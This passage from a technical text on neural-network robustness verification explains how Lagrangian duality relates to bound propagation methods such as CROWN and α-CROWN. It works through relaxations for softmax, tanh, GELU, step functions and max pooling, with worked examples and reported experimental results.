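$$\min_{z \in [-1,1]^2} \big\{ \mu_1 z_1 + \mu_2 z_2 + \max(z_1, z_2) + \min(z_1, z_2) \big\} = \min_{z \in [-1,1]^2} \big\{ (\mu_1 + 1) z_1 + (\mu_2 + 1) z_2 \big\}.$$

The input contributes $-|\mu_1 - \mu_2|$ to the dual. At $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = -1$, both terms are zero, so the dual reaches 0 and has no gap. The separate envelopes give $-1$ at the same multipliers.

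The proof by conjugates breaks down because the inner minimisation involves a sum of functions of the same variables. The envelope of a sum can be above the sum of the envelopes, though never below it. Here the outputs sum to $z_1 + z_2$, which is linear and so is its own envelope, with value $0$ at $z = (0, 0)$. The two separate envelopes add up to $-1$ there, with outputs $(0, -1)$ that violate $y_1 + y_2 = z_1 + z_2$. Every point on the layer's graph satisfies this linear equation, so every mixture of such points does too.

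### Softmax and overlapping pooling windows

Softmax turns a vector of scores $s$ into positive weights that add up to 1, $\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_r e^{s_r}$. Each weight depends on all the scores, so the layer is interactive. For two scores in $[-1, 1]$, using a separate convex envelope for each weight allows the weights to add up to as little as 0.945, which happens when both scores are 0. The dual of the exact problem keeps the total at 1.

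Max pooling becomes interactive when its windows overlap. Suppose two windows share the entries $z_2$ and $z_3$, each in $[0, 1]$, and all their other entries are fixed at 0. Both windows output $\max(z_2, z_3)$, so the difference between the outputs is always 0. At $z_2 = z_3 = 0.5$, separate envelopes allow the first output to be as low as 0.5 and the second to be as high as $\min(1,\, z_2 + z_3) = 1$, so the relaxed difference can fall to $-0.5$.

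The tighter bound requires solving a harder inner problem. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) calls a general layer $h$ "simple" if $\mu^\top x - \lambda^\top h(x)$ can be maximised efficiently over a box. Entry-wise activations qualify because the maximisation splits into one-variable problems. For softmax over $K$ scores, it is a non-convex problem in $K$ variables. Overlapping pooling windows can link the entries of a whole layer in a chain.

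The solver also has to find the global minimum, or a proven lower bound on it. A local search may stop at a value that is too high, and the verifier could then accept a network that isn't robust. For a general activation of one variable, Dvijotham and colleagues cut the interval into short pieces and bound $\mu z$ and $-\lambda\sigma(z)$ separately on each piece. In the running example, with $\mu = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, four pieces give a bound of $-1.5$ and eight give $-1.25$, while the true minimum is $-1$. This approach soon becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. With 16 scores and four pieces per score, there are $4^{16}$ boxes, more than four billion.

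Special structure can make the joint problem tractable. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, minimise $c^\top \mathrm{softmax}(s)$ exactly when each score has its own interval and $c$ is fixed. With $y_j = e^{s_j}$, the objective becomes the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

If all the other entries are fixed, this ratio is monotonic in $y_j$, so some minimum has every score at an end of its interval. The best of these $2^K$ combinations gives the scores with the smallest coefficients their upper limits and the rest their lower limits. The solver can therefore sort the coefficients and try the $K + 1$ possible places to switch from upper to lower limits, which takes time proportional to $K \log K$ in total.

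Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this on small image classifiers with attention layers, which use softmax to weight the parts of an image. One model distinguished handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches per image, and each pixel's value could change by up to 0.03. CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, proved robustness for 20.3 per cent of the correctly classified test images. With the exact softmax step, the figure was 77.8 per cent.

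In the notation used here, Rezazadeh and Davoodi solve the inner problem with $\mu = 0$ and $\lambda = -c$. Setting $\mu$ to zero ignores the equations that link the scores through the input. They prove that their bound is the best possible for any method that uses only the separate score intervals, so a better bound needs more information, such as correlations between scores. A dual method would use those correlations through a nonzero $\mu$. But the argument about endpoints fails with the extra term $\mu^\top s$, because the objective may now fall and then rise as a single score increases.

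What we count as a layer matters for the same reason. We can treat the affine map and the two ReLUs of the running example as a single layer with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both outputs depend on both inputs, so this layer is interactive. The inner minimisation at $\mu = 0$ is then the exact problem, and the dual bound rises from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, which proves robustness. Treating a whole network as one layer would close the gap in the same way, but computing a single value of the dual function would be as hard as verifying the network.

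## How is bound propagation a solution of the dual?

Fast verifiers usually use bound propagation rather than a general solver for the relaxed problem or its dual. Bound propagation passes a linear lower bound on the margin backward through the layers until it depends only on the input. The coefficients it computes are multipliers, although the method is defined without reference to them, and the bound it returns is a value of the dual function.

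### The backward pass

The verifier first needs pre-activation bounds and two lines for each neuron, one below the activation and one above it:

$$\underline{s}\,z + \underline{t} \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; \overline{s}\,z + \overline{t} \qquad \text{for } \underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}.$$

For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the upper side of the triangle, with slope $\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$, and the lower line is $\alpha z$ for some $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$. For a stable ReLU, both lines coincide with the function. The pass then has five steps:

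1. Start with the margin $c^\top x^{(L)} + c_0$, which is linear in the last activations.
2. Replace each activation with one of its lines: the lower line if its coefficient is positive, the upper line if it is negative. The result is linear in the pre-activations and never exceeds the margin.
3. Substitute $z = Wx + b$. This multiplies the coefficients by $W^\top$ and adds the bias terms to the constant.
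4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer, until only the input is left.
5. Find the worst input. In a box, each entry goes to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) call this procedure backsubstitution. They prove it sound by showing that, after every step, the current linear expression still bounds the original quantity.

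The running example has only one activation layer, so we need a slightly deeper network to see the steps repeat. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ again range over $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1, \quad v = y_1 - y_2 - 0.5, \quad \text{margin} = 1.2 - w,$$

where $y_1$, $y_2$ and $w$ are the ReLU outputs for $z_1$, $z_2$ and $v$. The difference $y_1 - y_2$ is never more than 1, so $v$ is at most 0.5 and the exact minimum margin is 0.7. The first-layer limits are $[-2, 2]$ and $[-1, 1]$. For $v$ we take the limits $[-1.5, 1.5]$, which interval arithmetic gives.

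| Step | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| Start | $1.2 - w$ |
| Upper line, $w \le 0.5v + 0.75$ | $0.45 - 0.5v$ |
| Substitute $v$ | $0.7 - 0.5y_1 + 0.5y_2$ |
| Upper line for $y_1$, lower line for $y_2$ | $0.2 - 0.25z_1 + 0.5\alpha z_2$ |
| Substitute $z_1$ and $z_2$ | $0.2 + (0.5\alpha - 0.25)x_1 - 0.25x_2$ |

At the worst input, the last expression equals $-0.05 - |0.5\alpha - 0.25|$. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is $-0.3$, which does not prove robustness.

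### Every choice of lines is a choice of multipliers

Write the coefficient of each activation as $-\lambda$ and the coefficient of each pre-activation as $-\mu$. Steps 1 and 3 then become

$$\lambda^{(L-1)} = -c, \qquad \lambda^{(l-1)} = W^{(l)\top}\mu^{(l)},$$

the same equations that keep the dual function finite. Step 2 becomes

$$\mu = \overline{s}\,\lambda^+ - \underline{s}\,\lambda^-.$$

This choice of $\mu$ makes the minimisation over each pre-activation trivial. In the Lagrangian of the relaxation with these two lines, a neuron contributes

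$$\mu z - \lambda^+(\overline{s}z + \overline{t}) + \lambda^-(\underline{s}z + \underline{t}) = -\lambda^+\,\overline{t} + \lambda^-\,\underline{t},$$

because the terms in $z$ cancel. These are the constants that the backward pass picks up in step 2. The biases and the worst input supply the other terms of the dual function, so the two totals agree. Weak duality then gives a second proof that the method is sound: whatever valid lines we choose, the result cannot exceed the relaxed minimum, which in turn cannot exceed the true one.

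In the example, the second-layer neuron has $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$. The first-layer neurons have $\lambda = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $\mu = (0.25, -0.5\alpha)$. These values give the same bound in the dual of the full triangle relaxation, because $\max(0, z) - \alpha z$ has minimum 0 for every $\alpha$ in $[0, 1]$.

Kern and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, bound propagation gives the same bound as a linear programming solver when both use only one lower and one upper line per neuron. The triangle relaxation has two lower sides, which bound propagation replaces with a single line $\alpha z$. Any loss relative to the triangle relaxation therefore comes from the choice of $\alpha$.

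### The slopes that different algorithms use

Salman and colleagues show that several well-known verifiers are versions of this pass with different lower slopes. Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify make the lower line parallel to the upper one. Wong and Kolter use the same slope in practice, so their algorithm coincides with Fast-Lin. CROWN and DeepPoly do not require the lines to be parallel and set the lower slope separately for each neuron.

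Kern and colleagues list CROWN and DeepPoly among the verifiers that minimise the area between the two lines. For an unstable ReLU, $\alpha$ affects this area only through the term $-\alpha(\overline{z}^2 - \underline{z}^2)/2$. The area is therefore smallest at $\alpha = 1$ if the interval extends further above zero than below, and at $\alpha = 0$ if it extends further below.

| Algorithm | Lower slope for an unstable ReLU |
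|---|---|
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify, Wong and Kolter | $\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$, parallel to the upper line |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or 1, whichever gives the smaller area |
| α-CROWN | any value in $[0, 1]$, found by optimisation |

Interval arithmetic also fits the scheme. It uses horizontal lines on both sides, so every $\mu$ is zero.

According to Salman and colleagues, CROWN and DeepPoly can achieve better verification results than Fast-Lin and DeepZ. But the smallest area does not always give the best bound on the margin, because the area is a property of one neuron, while the best slope also depends on the rest of the network and on the objective. In the example above, $z_2$ has the symmetric interval $[-1, 1]$, so all slopes give the same area, but the bound varies from $-0.3$ at $\alpha = 0$ or $1$ to $-0.05$ at $\alpha = 0.5$, which happens to be the parallel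 slope.

### Optimising the slopes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treat the slopes as variables. Their method, now known as α-CROWN, computes the bound with a backward pass, differentiates it with respect to every $\alpha$, takes a gradient step and moves any slope that has left $[0, 1]$ back to the nearest end. The worst input has a closed formula, so the slopes are the only variables. (The paper's formula for the lower bound has a minimum over $\alpha$, but it should be a maximum, since every $\alpha$ gives a valid lower bound and we want the highest.)

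If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the best slopes give the same value as the linear program. In the example, the triangles in the first layer allow $v$ to reach 1, at the input $(0, 1)$ with $y_1 = 1.5$ and $y_2 = 0$. The upper line then allows $w = 1.25$, so the linear program's minimum is $-0.05$, the same value that the backward pass gives at $\alpha = 0.5$.

Xu and colleagues point out that gradient steps may not find the best slopes $\alpha$. As Dvijotham and colleagues had objected, the bound for a deeper network multiplies slopes from different layers, so it is not a concave function of them. The bound equals the linear program's optimal value at the best $\alpha$, but a particular run may stop below that value and still give a valid bound.

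### Why slopes in this range are enough

The dual allows any real $\mu$ for each neuron, but α-CROWN searches only a small part of that space. This restriction does not weaken the best bound it can find if the pre-activation bounds contain every value that the relaxed earlier layers allow.

To see why, we can read any multipliers as lines. If $\lambda$ is positive, the neuron contributes the same amount to the dual function as the lowest line of slope $\mu/\lambda$ that stays above the ReLU on the interval. If $\lambda$ is negative, $\mu/\lambda$ is the slope of a line below the ReLU, as high as possible. Most of these lines are worse than necessary:

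- An upper line steeper than the triangle's side touches the graph at $(\underline{z}, 0)$ and lies above the side everywhere to the right of that point. A shallower one touches at $(\overline{z}, \overline{z})$ and lies above the side everywhere to the left.
- A lower line with slope above 1 touches at $(\overline{z}, \overline{z})$ and lies below the line $z$ to the left of it. One with negative slope touches at $(\underline{z}, 0)$ and lies below zero to the right of it.

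Moving an upper slope toward $\overline{z}/(\overline{z} - \underline{z})$, or a lower slope into $[0, 1]$, gives a line at least as tight at every point inside the interval. Kern and colleagues prove a version of this for general activations, showing that slopes outside the range found on the convex hull's boundary are never needed.

We can now improve any set of multipliers one layer at a time, starting at the top, where $\lambda = -c$. Once each neuron in the last activation layer has a line (a neuron with $\lambda = 0$ needs none, and $\mu = 0$ is best for it), we minimise a linear function of $z^{(L-1)}$ over the values that the earlier relaxed layers allow. Tighter lines never lower this function inside the pre-activation limits, so the minimum cannot fall if all the allowed values are inside those limits. By strong duality, suitable multipliers in the earlier layers reach this minimum,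 so we adjust them to the new function and repeat the argument one layer down.

At the input, every line has the form that α-CROWN uses, and the bound is at least the best dual value. By weak duality, it cannot be higher, so the two are equal. Some choice of slopes attains this value, because the bound is continuous in $\alpha$ and each $\alpha$ lies in a closed interval.

Bound propagation always gives bounds that satisfy the condition. Each bound on a neuron is a dual objective value for the network truncated at that neuron, so by weak duality it cannot exclude any value the neuron can take under the relaxation of the earlier layers. Solving a linear program for each neuron, layer by layer, also gives bounds that satisfy the condition.

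### When the pre-activation bounds are tighter

Tighter limits can come from the exact range of a neuron, from the specification or from a case split. They still help bound propagation because they lower the upper lines. But bound propagation uses the limits only to place the lines, while the linear program also imposes them as constraints on $z$, so the two optima can differ.

The earlier disc example shows how much this can matter. The objective was $-y_2$, and the limit $z_1 \ge 1$ left $(1, 0)$ as the only possible input, so the relaxed minimum was $-1$. The first neuron does not affect the objective, so its $\lambda$ is zero and the backward pass sets its $\mu$ to zero. The pass then minimises $-1 - 0.5x_2$ over the whole disc and returns $-1.5$. No choice of slope can improve this bound, because the second neuron uses its upper line. The general dual can approach $-1$, but only by raising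 the $\mu$ that the pass set to zero. If we replace the disc with a regular octagon that has a corner at $(1, 0)$, the relaxed problem is a linear program with minimum $-1$, and bound propagation still returns $-1.5$.

Xu and colleagues report the same difference for case splits, where a verifier assumes that some neurons are on or off. After a split, the two methods are no longer equivalent, even with the same limits and the best slopes. β-CROWN, a later version, adds a multiplier for each split.

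### Can both sides of a triangle be active?

Wong and Kolter justified the sign rule in step 2 by claiming that a neuron's upper and lower constraints never both hold with equality. If so, one of the two multipliers must be zero by complementary slackness, which says that at an optimum, a constraint that doesn't hold with equality has a zero multiplier. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues repeat this argument in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), where they derive a dual for comparing a network's outputs on two nearby inputs.

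The claim fails at the triangle's two outer corners, and an optimum can lie at one of them. If we change the margin in the running example to $2.5 - y_1 + y_2$, the relaxed minimum is 0.5, and the only point that attains it has input $(1, 1)$ and $z_1 = y_1 = 2$. At that point, $y_1 \ge z_1$ and $y_1 \le 0.5z_1 + 1$ both hold with equality.

The multipliers on a neuron's upper and lower constraints can also both be positive at the optimum. For example, the first neuron can have a multiplier of 1.5 on its upper constraint and 0.5 on its lower constraint $y_1 \ge z_1$, with $\mu_1 = 0.25$ and $\mu_2 = 0$. The first neuron then contributes $-1.5$, the second 0 and the input $-0.5$, so the dual value is $2.5 - 1.5 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which is optimal.

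The published backward formulas are still correct, because subtracting the smaller of the two multipliers from both never lowers the bound. The claim itself is true when the two lines are parallel, as they are with the slope Fukuda and colleagues use in practice.

### Beating a linear program with fixed bounds

α-CROWN can give a higher bound than a linear program if it also improves the pre-activation bounds. A linear program needs these limits in advance, because they determine the slopes of the triangles. If the limits were variables, the constraints would contain products and quotients of variables and the problem would no longer be linear. In bound propagation, each limit is the result of another backward pass, so it also depends on the slopes in earlier layers. Xu and colleagues differentiate through these passes as well.

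In the two-layer example, suppose both first-layer neurons have the lower slope $\alpha$, somewhere between 0 and 0.5. Backward passes from $v$ give the limits

$$-1.5 \;\le\; v \;\le\; 1.5 - \alpha.$$

Since $v$ never exceeds its upper limit, neither does the bound on $w$, and the final pass gives a margin of at least $1.2 - (1.5 - \alpha) = \alpha - 0.3$.

| Method | Limits on $v$ | Lower bound on the margin |
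|---|---|---|
| Backward pass with $\alpha = 0$ | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $-0.3$ |
| Linear program with the same limits | $[-1.5, 1.5]$ | $-0.05$ |
| Backward passes with $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout | $[-1.5, 1]$ | 0.2 |

As $\alpha$ rises from zero, the bound exceeds the linear program's once $\alpha$ passes 0.25 and becomes positive at $\alpha = 0.3$. The verifier can then prove robustness, although the linear program with the original limits cannot. This does not contradict weak duality, because the narrower limits define a different relaxed problem. A linear program with the new limits also gives 0.2.

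Xu and colleagues observed the same order in an experiment. They set the slopes with a fast heuristic, computed the limits and solved the resulting linear program. Its bound was much tighter than that of the unoptimised pass. Within the 200 gradient steps they plotted, the optimised pass quickly produced a tighter bound than this linear program. A new linear program with the optimised limits gave a slightly tighter bound than the optimised pass, so the gradient steps had not quite reached the best value for those limits.

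### What the passes cost

Suppose a network has $L$ layers of $n$ neurons. Passing one linear function back through one layer takes about $n^2$ multiplications, so bounding a single margin takes about $Ln^2$. The pre-activation bounds take far more computation, because every neuron needs its own passes. Bounding the $n$ neurons of layer $l$ from one side takes about $ln^3$ multiplications, and the sum over all layers is about $L^2n^3/2$. Kern and colleagues likewise give a running time quadratic in the number of layers. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the margin takes roughly ten million multiplications, while the lower limits alone take about 50 billion. These multiplications form matrix products, which graphics processors (GPUs) compute quickly. Linear programming would require solving about 10,000 programs for the same lower limits.

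Using parallel lines reduces this work. Because both lines have the same slope, the coefficients do not depend on signs, and one set gives both the upper and lower limits. Wong and Kolter use this to build the limits layer by layer, but they still need one pass for each input dimension and one for each unstable neuron. They say these passes are the part of their method that scales worst. Training their robust classifier for handwritten digits took about five hours on one GPU, between 100 and 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training.

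Optimising the slopes multiplies the computation by the number of gradient steps. Kern and colleagues used four processor cores to run α-CROWN on a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons. It verified 27 images in 16 seconds with its initial slopes, and 33 images in 3,185 seconds after 20 gradient steps for each output bound.

On a GPU, optimised passes can still be much faster than linear programming. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with BaBSR, which splits problems by a similar rule but bounds each subproblem with a linear program. On the easiest set of tests with small colour images, BaBSR averaged 585 subproblems and 522.5 seconds, while their verifier averaged 2,589 subproblems and 11.9 seconds. Their verifier took about 0.005 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.9 for BaBSR, partly because the GPU bounds hundreds of subproblems at once.

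## What does duality give to verifiers for sigmoid, tanh, GELU, max pooling and other activations?

Bound propagation needs one line above and one line below every activation. For the ReLU, the triangle relaxation gives these lines directly. Curved activations such as tanh and GELU are harder, because an upper line that passes below the graph anywhere on the interval can make the verifier accept a network that isn't robust. The dual gives a rule for finding valid lines for any activation.

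### Choose a slope, then compute the offset

Pick any slope $m$ and set

$$b(m) = \max_{\underline{z} \le z \le \overline{z}} \{\sigma(z) - mz\}.$$

Then $\sigma(z) \le mz + b(m)$ on the whole interval, and no smaller offset works with that slope. The minimum of the same expression, $a(m)$, gives the highest valid lower line of slope $m$.

These offsets already appear in the dual. A neuron contributes $\min_z\{\mu z - \lambda\sigma(z)\}$ to the dual function. If $\lambda$ is positive, we can factor it out:

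$$\min_z \{\mu z - \lambda\,\sigma(z)\} = -\lambda \max_z \Big\{\sigma(z) - \frac{\mu}{\lambda}\,z\Big\} = -\lambda\, b\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\right).$$

If $\lambda$ is negative, the same step gives $-\lambda\,a(\mu/\lambda)$. The multiplier $\mu$ therefore sets the slope of a line, and the verifier evaluates the neuron's term by shifting that line until it touches the activation's graph. To support a new entry-wise activation, a verifier needs only a routine that solves this one-dimensional problem.

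Take tanh on $[-1, 1]$. Its derivative is $1 - \tanh^2 z$, so $\tanh z - mz$ can reach its maximum only at an end of the interval or where $\tanh z = \pm\sqrt{1 - m}$. Comparing these candidates gives the upper line for each slope:

| Slope $m$ | Where the line touches tanh | Offset $b(m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $z = 1$ | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | $z = 0.881$ | 0.266 |
| 0.816 | $z = -1$ and $z = 0.458$ | 0.055 |
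| 1 | $z = -1$ | 0.238 |

All four lines are valid, but the line of slope 1 is worse than the line of slope 0.816 everywhere except at $z = -1$, where they meet. Slopes below 0.420, the slope of tanh at $z = 1$, are worse than necessary in the same way. The optimiser can therefore choose an upper slope between 0.420 and 0.816 for this tanh neuron, whereas an unstable ReLU has only one useful upper slope.

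### The running example with other activations

We can keep the running example's inputs and weights and replace its two ReLUs with another activation $\sigma$, so that the margin is $2.5 - \sigma(z_1) - \sigma(z_2)$. As before, $\lambda = 1$ for both neurons, both affine equations get the same multiplier $m \ge 0$, and the pre-activations range over $[-2, 2]$. The dual function is

$$g(m) = 2.5 - 2m - 2\,b(m).$$

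GELU is $z$ times the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and Swish is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. Both resemble a rounded ReLU.

| Activation | Best $m$ | $b(m)$ | Best dual bound | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 1 | $-0.5$ | 0.5 |
| GELU | 0.5 | 0.954 | $-0.409$ | 0.546 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 0.762 | $-0.023$ | 0.738 |
| tanh | 0.420 | 0.342 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
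| sigmoid | 0.197 | 0.534 | 1.038 | 1.038 |

The dual bound is exact for tanh and sigmoid. The relaxed optimum is at the input $(1, 0)$, where both pre-activations equal 1. The upper envelope of tanh on $[-2, 2]$ coincides with tanh from about $z = 0.77$ upward, so the relaxed outputs at this input are actual tanh outputs. Smoothness alone is not enough, because GELU is also smooth but its upper envelope is the chord between the two ends of its graph, which lies well above GELU at $z = 1$.

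Tanh has no gap here only because of where the optimum lies. If we restrict $x_1$ to $[-1, 0]$, the relaxed optimum moves to $z_1 = z_2 = 0$, where tanh is 0 but its upper envelope is 0.199. The exact minimum is then 2.5, but the dual bound is 2.102.

### The first experiments with tanh and sigmoid

In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues solved the one-dimensional problem in closed form for sigmoid and tanh. They tested their verifier on MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers with these activations, because for ReLU networks their dual gives the same bound as Ehlers's linear program. They allowed 300 seconds for each pair of a test image and a rival class.

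For perturbations of up to two brightness levels per pixel, out of about 255, their verified upper bound on the error rate nearly matched the lower bound found by an attack. They compared their method with a semidefinite program that applies only to networks with one hidden layer and gave a non-trivial bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units. They also verified classifiers of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and believed their bounds were the first non-trivial ones on that data set, although they called the model's quality rather poor.

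The closed forms for tanh are worth deriving afresh, because two published versions contain misprints that would make a verifier unsound. The main text of Kern and colleagues' paper has arctan instead of the inverse hyperbolic tangent, though their appendix has the right function. At slope 0.5 on $[-2, 2]$, the misprint puts the candidate at $z = 0.615$ and gives the offset 0.240 instead of 0.266, so the upper line passes below tanh at $z = 0.881$. Dvijotham and colleagues' appendix lists the positive candidate twice, when the second should be negative, so a verifier that copied the formula would miss the point where the lower line has to touch tanh. Comparing each line with the activation on a fine grid would catch both errors.

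### Activations without a closed form

For GELU and Swish, no simple formula gives the points where the derivative equals $m$. The piecewise method of Dvijotham and colleagues bounds the activation on each short piece by its values at the two ends, which is valid only where the activation is monotonic. On the piece $[-1, -0.5]$, GELU equals $-0.159$ at the left end and $-0.154$ at the right, but it falls to $-0.170$ near $z = -0.75$, so the values at the ends miss the minimum.

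A general optimiser with guaranteed error bounds would avoid this mistake, but the verifier would have to run it for every neuron at every gradient step on the slopes. Kern and colleagues avoid that cost in their verifier SLiR, short for Shifting-based Linear Relaxations. SLiR proceeds in three steps:

1. It approximates the activation by straight segments, each as long as possible within a target error of about $10^{-4}$.
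2. It shifts every segment up until the segment provably lies above the activation. A second copy, shifted down, lies below.
3. For each slope $m$, it finds the offset from the shifted segments instead of the activation. The maximum is always at an end of some segment.

The first two steps happen once, before the gradient steps begin. The shifted segments may not connect, so the third step has to check both ends of every segment.

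The proof in the second step needs only a Lipschitz constant for the activation. Tanh illustrates the method, since we already know the answer. Suppose we want an upper limit on $\tanh z - 0.5z$ over $[0, 1]$, and know only that tanh has Lipschitz constant 1 and takes the values 0 and 0.762 at the two ends. Starting from each end, tanh can rise no faster than slope 1, so

$$\tanh z \le z \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tanh z \le 0.762 + (1 - z).$$

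After we subtract $0.5z$, the lower of these two limits peaks at 0.440, near $z = 0.881$, while the true maximum is 0.266. If we evaluate tanh there and repeat the argument on each side of that point, the limit falls to 0.397, and further evaluations bring it as close to 0.266 as we like. This is the Piyavskii method, a standard technique for global optimisation.

The usual version treats $\tanh z - 0.5z$ as a single function with Lipschitz constant 1.5, so its first limit would be 0.881, twice as high. Kern and colleagues prove that applying the Lipschitz constant to the activation alone, as above, is never looser. They also let the user supply different Lipschitz constants for different parts of the curve, which helps with functions that are steep only in places.

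The method replaces a lot of hand-written code. For the single-variable activations that both tools support, α-CROWN's relaxations take 1,340 lines and SLiR's take 154.

### What SLiR gains in practice

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on 100 MNIST images per activation, with a perturbation of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table shows how many images each tool verified, after slope optimisation where supported. SOL computes one near-optimal pair of lines per neuron, and the example-guided method computes templates in advance. The second column counts the images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can verify more than that. LiSHT is $z\tanh z$, and Mish is $z\tanh(\ln(1 + e^z))$.

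| Activation | No attack found | SOL | Example-guided | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 73 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 76 | 74 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | not supported | 28 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | not supported | 11 | 9 | 86 |

The headline figure of 7.8 times more verified properties comes from LiSHT, where SLiR verified 86 images and the best competitor verified 11. No tool verified any CIFAR-10 images for LiSHT. For GELU and Swish, which are far more common in large networks, SLiR was at best slightly ahead of SOL. On CIFAR-10, SLiR verified 21 images for GELU and 23 for Swish, while SOL verified 20 and 24.

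The large differences come more from whether a verifier relaxes an activation as a whole or in parts than from slope optimisation. SLiR verified 81 of the LiSHT images with its initial slopes, before optimising them for the margin. α-CROWN has its own relaxations for some activations and breaks others into elementary operations. If a verifier treats $z\tanh z$ on $[-1, 1]$ as a product of two separate quantities, $z$ and $\tanh z$, even the best convex relaxation of the product allows an output of $-0.762$ when both factors are 0, because it includes mixtures of $(1, -0.762)$ and $(-1, 0.762)$. The real function is never negative, and a verifier that applies the slope-and-offset rule to the whole function immediately gets the lower bound 0.

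Breaking up a function also adds layers. For Mish, which α-CROWN breaks up, α-CROWN took 16,172 seconds in total, compared with 6,213 for SLiR. For GELU, which α-CROWN handles directly, it took 3,488 seconds, compared with 5,794 for SLiR.

SLiR and α-CROWN performed almost equally where closed forms exist. Each verified 33 images on the six-layer sigmoid network, and on a tanh network of the same size SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN 20. Replacing the closed form with the segment method, which gives looser envelopes, reduced SLiR's count on the sigmoid network from 33 to 31.

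The optimiser also has to stay within the useful range of slopes. When Kern and colleagues let SLiR search a wider range, the number of verified LiSHT images fell from 86 to 79.

### Which theorems cover which activations

Salman and colleagues prove two duality theorems. Theorem 4.1 assumes that the activation bounds have finite Lipschitz constants, and Theorem 4.2 assumes that the layers are non-interactive. The first assumption is easy to check for a single-variable activation, because if the activation has Lipschitz constant $K$, so do its optimal bounds.

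| Layer | How to find the offset | Lipschitz bounds? | Non-interactive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | ends and breakpoints | yes | yes |
| Step | ends, and both sides of the jump | yes, but the constant can be huge | yes |
| Sigmoid, tanh, ELU | ends and closed-form points | yes | yes |
| GELU, Swish, Mish | piecewise-linear envelope | yes | yes |
| Square root, arccos | ends and closed-form points | not at 0 (square root) or $\pm 1$ (arccos) | yes |
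| Max pooling, separate windows | search over the entries | yes | yes |
| Max pooling, overlapping windows | joint problem | yes, for separate bounds | no |
| Softmax | joint problem | yes, for separate bounds | no |
| Learned curves | piecewise-linear envelope | yes, if the derivative is bounded | only if each curve has its own input |

For tanh, GELU and other curved activations, the relaxed problem is not a linear program. The best multipliers may therefore be infinite if the pre-activation bounds exclude values that the earlier relaxed layers allow.

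Kern and colleagues also derive closed forms for the square root and arccos, which can have this problem even without such a cut, as the earlier example with $\sqrt{z}$ showed. Any finite slope still gives a valid line. If the verifier can keep the argument of the square root above some positive number, the Lipschitz constant is finite.

### The step function

The step function outputs 0 for negative $z$ and 1 otherwise. When zero lies strictly inside the interval, its optimal upper bound rises with slope $1/|\underline{z}|$ from $(\underline{z}, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and then stays flat. Its optimal lower bound stays at 0 until $z = 0$ and then rises with slope $1/\overline{z}$ to $(\overline{z}, 1)$. The Lipschitz assumption holds, but with $\underline{z} = -0.001$ the constant is 1,000, and the best multiplier for such a neuron can be 1,000 times its $\lambda$. Both bounds are piecewise linear,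 so when the inputs form a box, the relaxed problem is a linear program and finite multipliers always reach the optimum.

It is easy to get the offset of a lower line wrong by overlooking values just to the left of the jump. For a line of slope 0.25 on $[-2, 2]$, the correct offset is 0, because $\sigma(z) - 0.25z$ approaches 0 as $z$ approaches zero from the left. Checking only $z = -2$, 0 and 2, where the expression equals 0.5, 1 and 0.5, would give an offset of 0.5. The line $0.25z + 0.5$ is not a lower bound, since it lies above the step function at $z = -1$, where the function is 0.

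### Max pooling

A max-pooling window has several inputs and one output, so the slope becomes a vector with one entry per input. For two inputs in $[0, 1]$, the slopes $(0, 0)$ give the upper bound 1 and the slopes $(1, 1)$ give $z_1 + z_2$. The optimal concave upper bound is the smaller of the two, $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$. Ehlers's linear program uses only $z_1 + z_2$ here, which allows an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. Salman and colleagues note that Ehlers's max-pooling bounds are not optimal.

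Dvijotham and colleagues solve the window's inner problem by assuming each input in turn is the largest. Once we fix the largest input's value $y$, the best value for every other input is either its lower limit or the smaller of $y$ and its upper limit, depending on the sign of its multiplier. That leaves a one-dimensional search over $y$.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, turn max pooling into ReLUs instead, using the identity

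$$\max(z_1, z_2) = z_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1).$$

Max pooling over two inputs can be rewritten as $\max(z_1, z_2) = z_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$. Repeating this step handles longer windows, and Wong and Kolter's backward network then computes the bound. The rewriting loses some precision. With both inputs in $[0, 1]$, the difference $z_2 - z_1$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$, and the ReLU triangle allows an output of up to $(z_1 + z_2 + 1)/2$. When both inputs are 0, this is 0.5, while the optimal bound gives 0.

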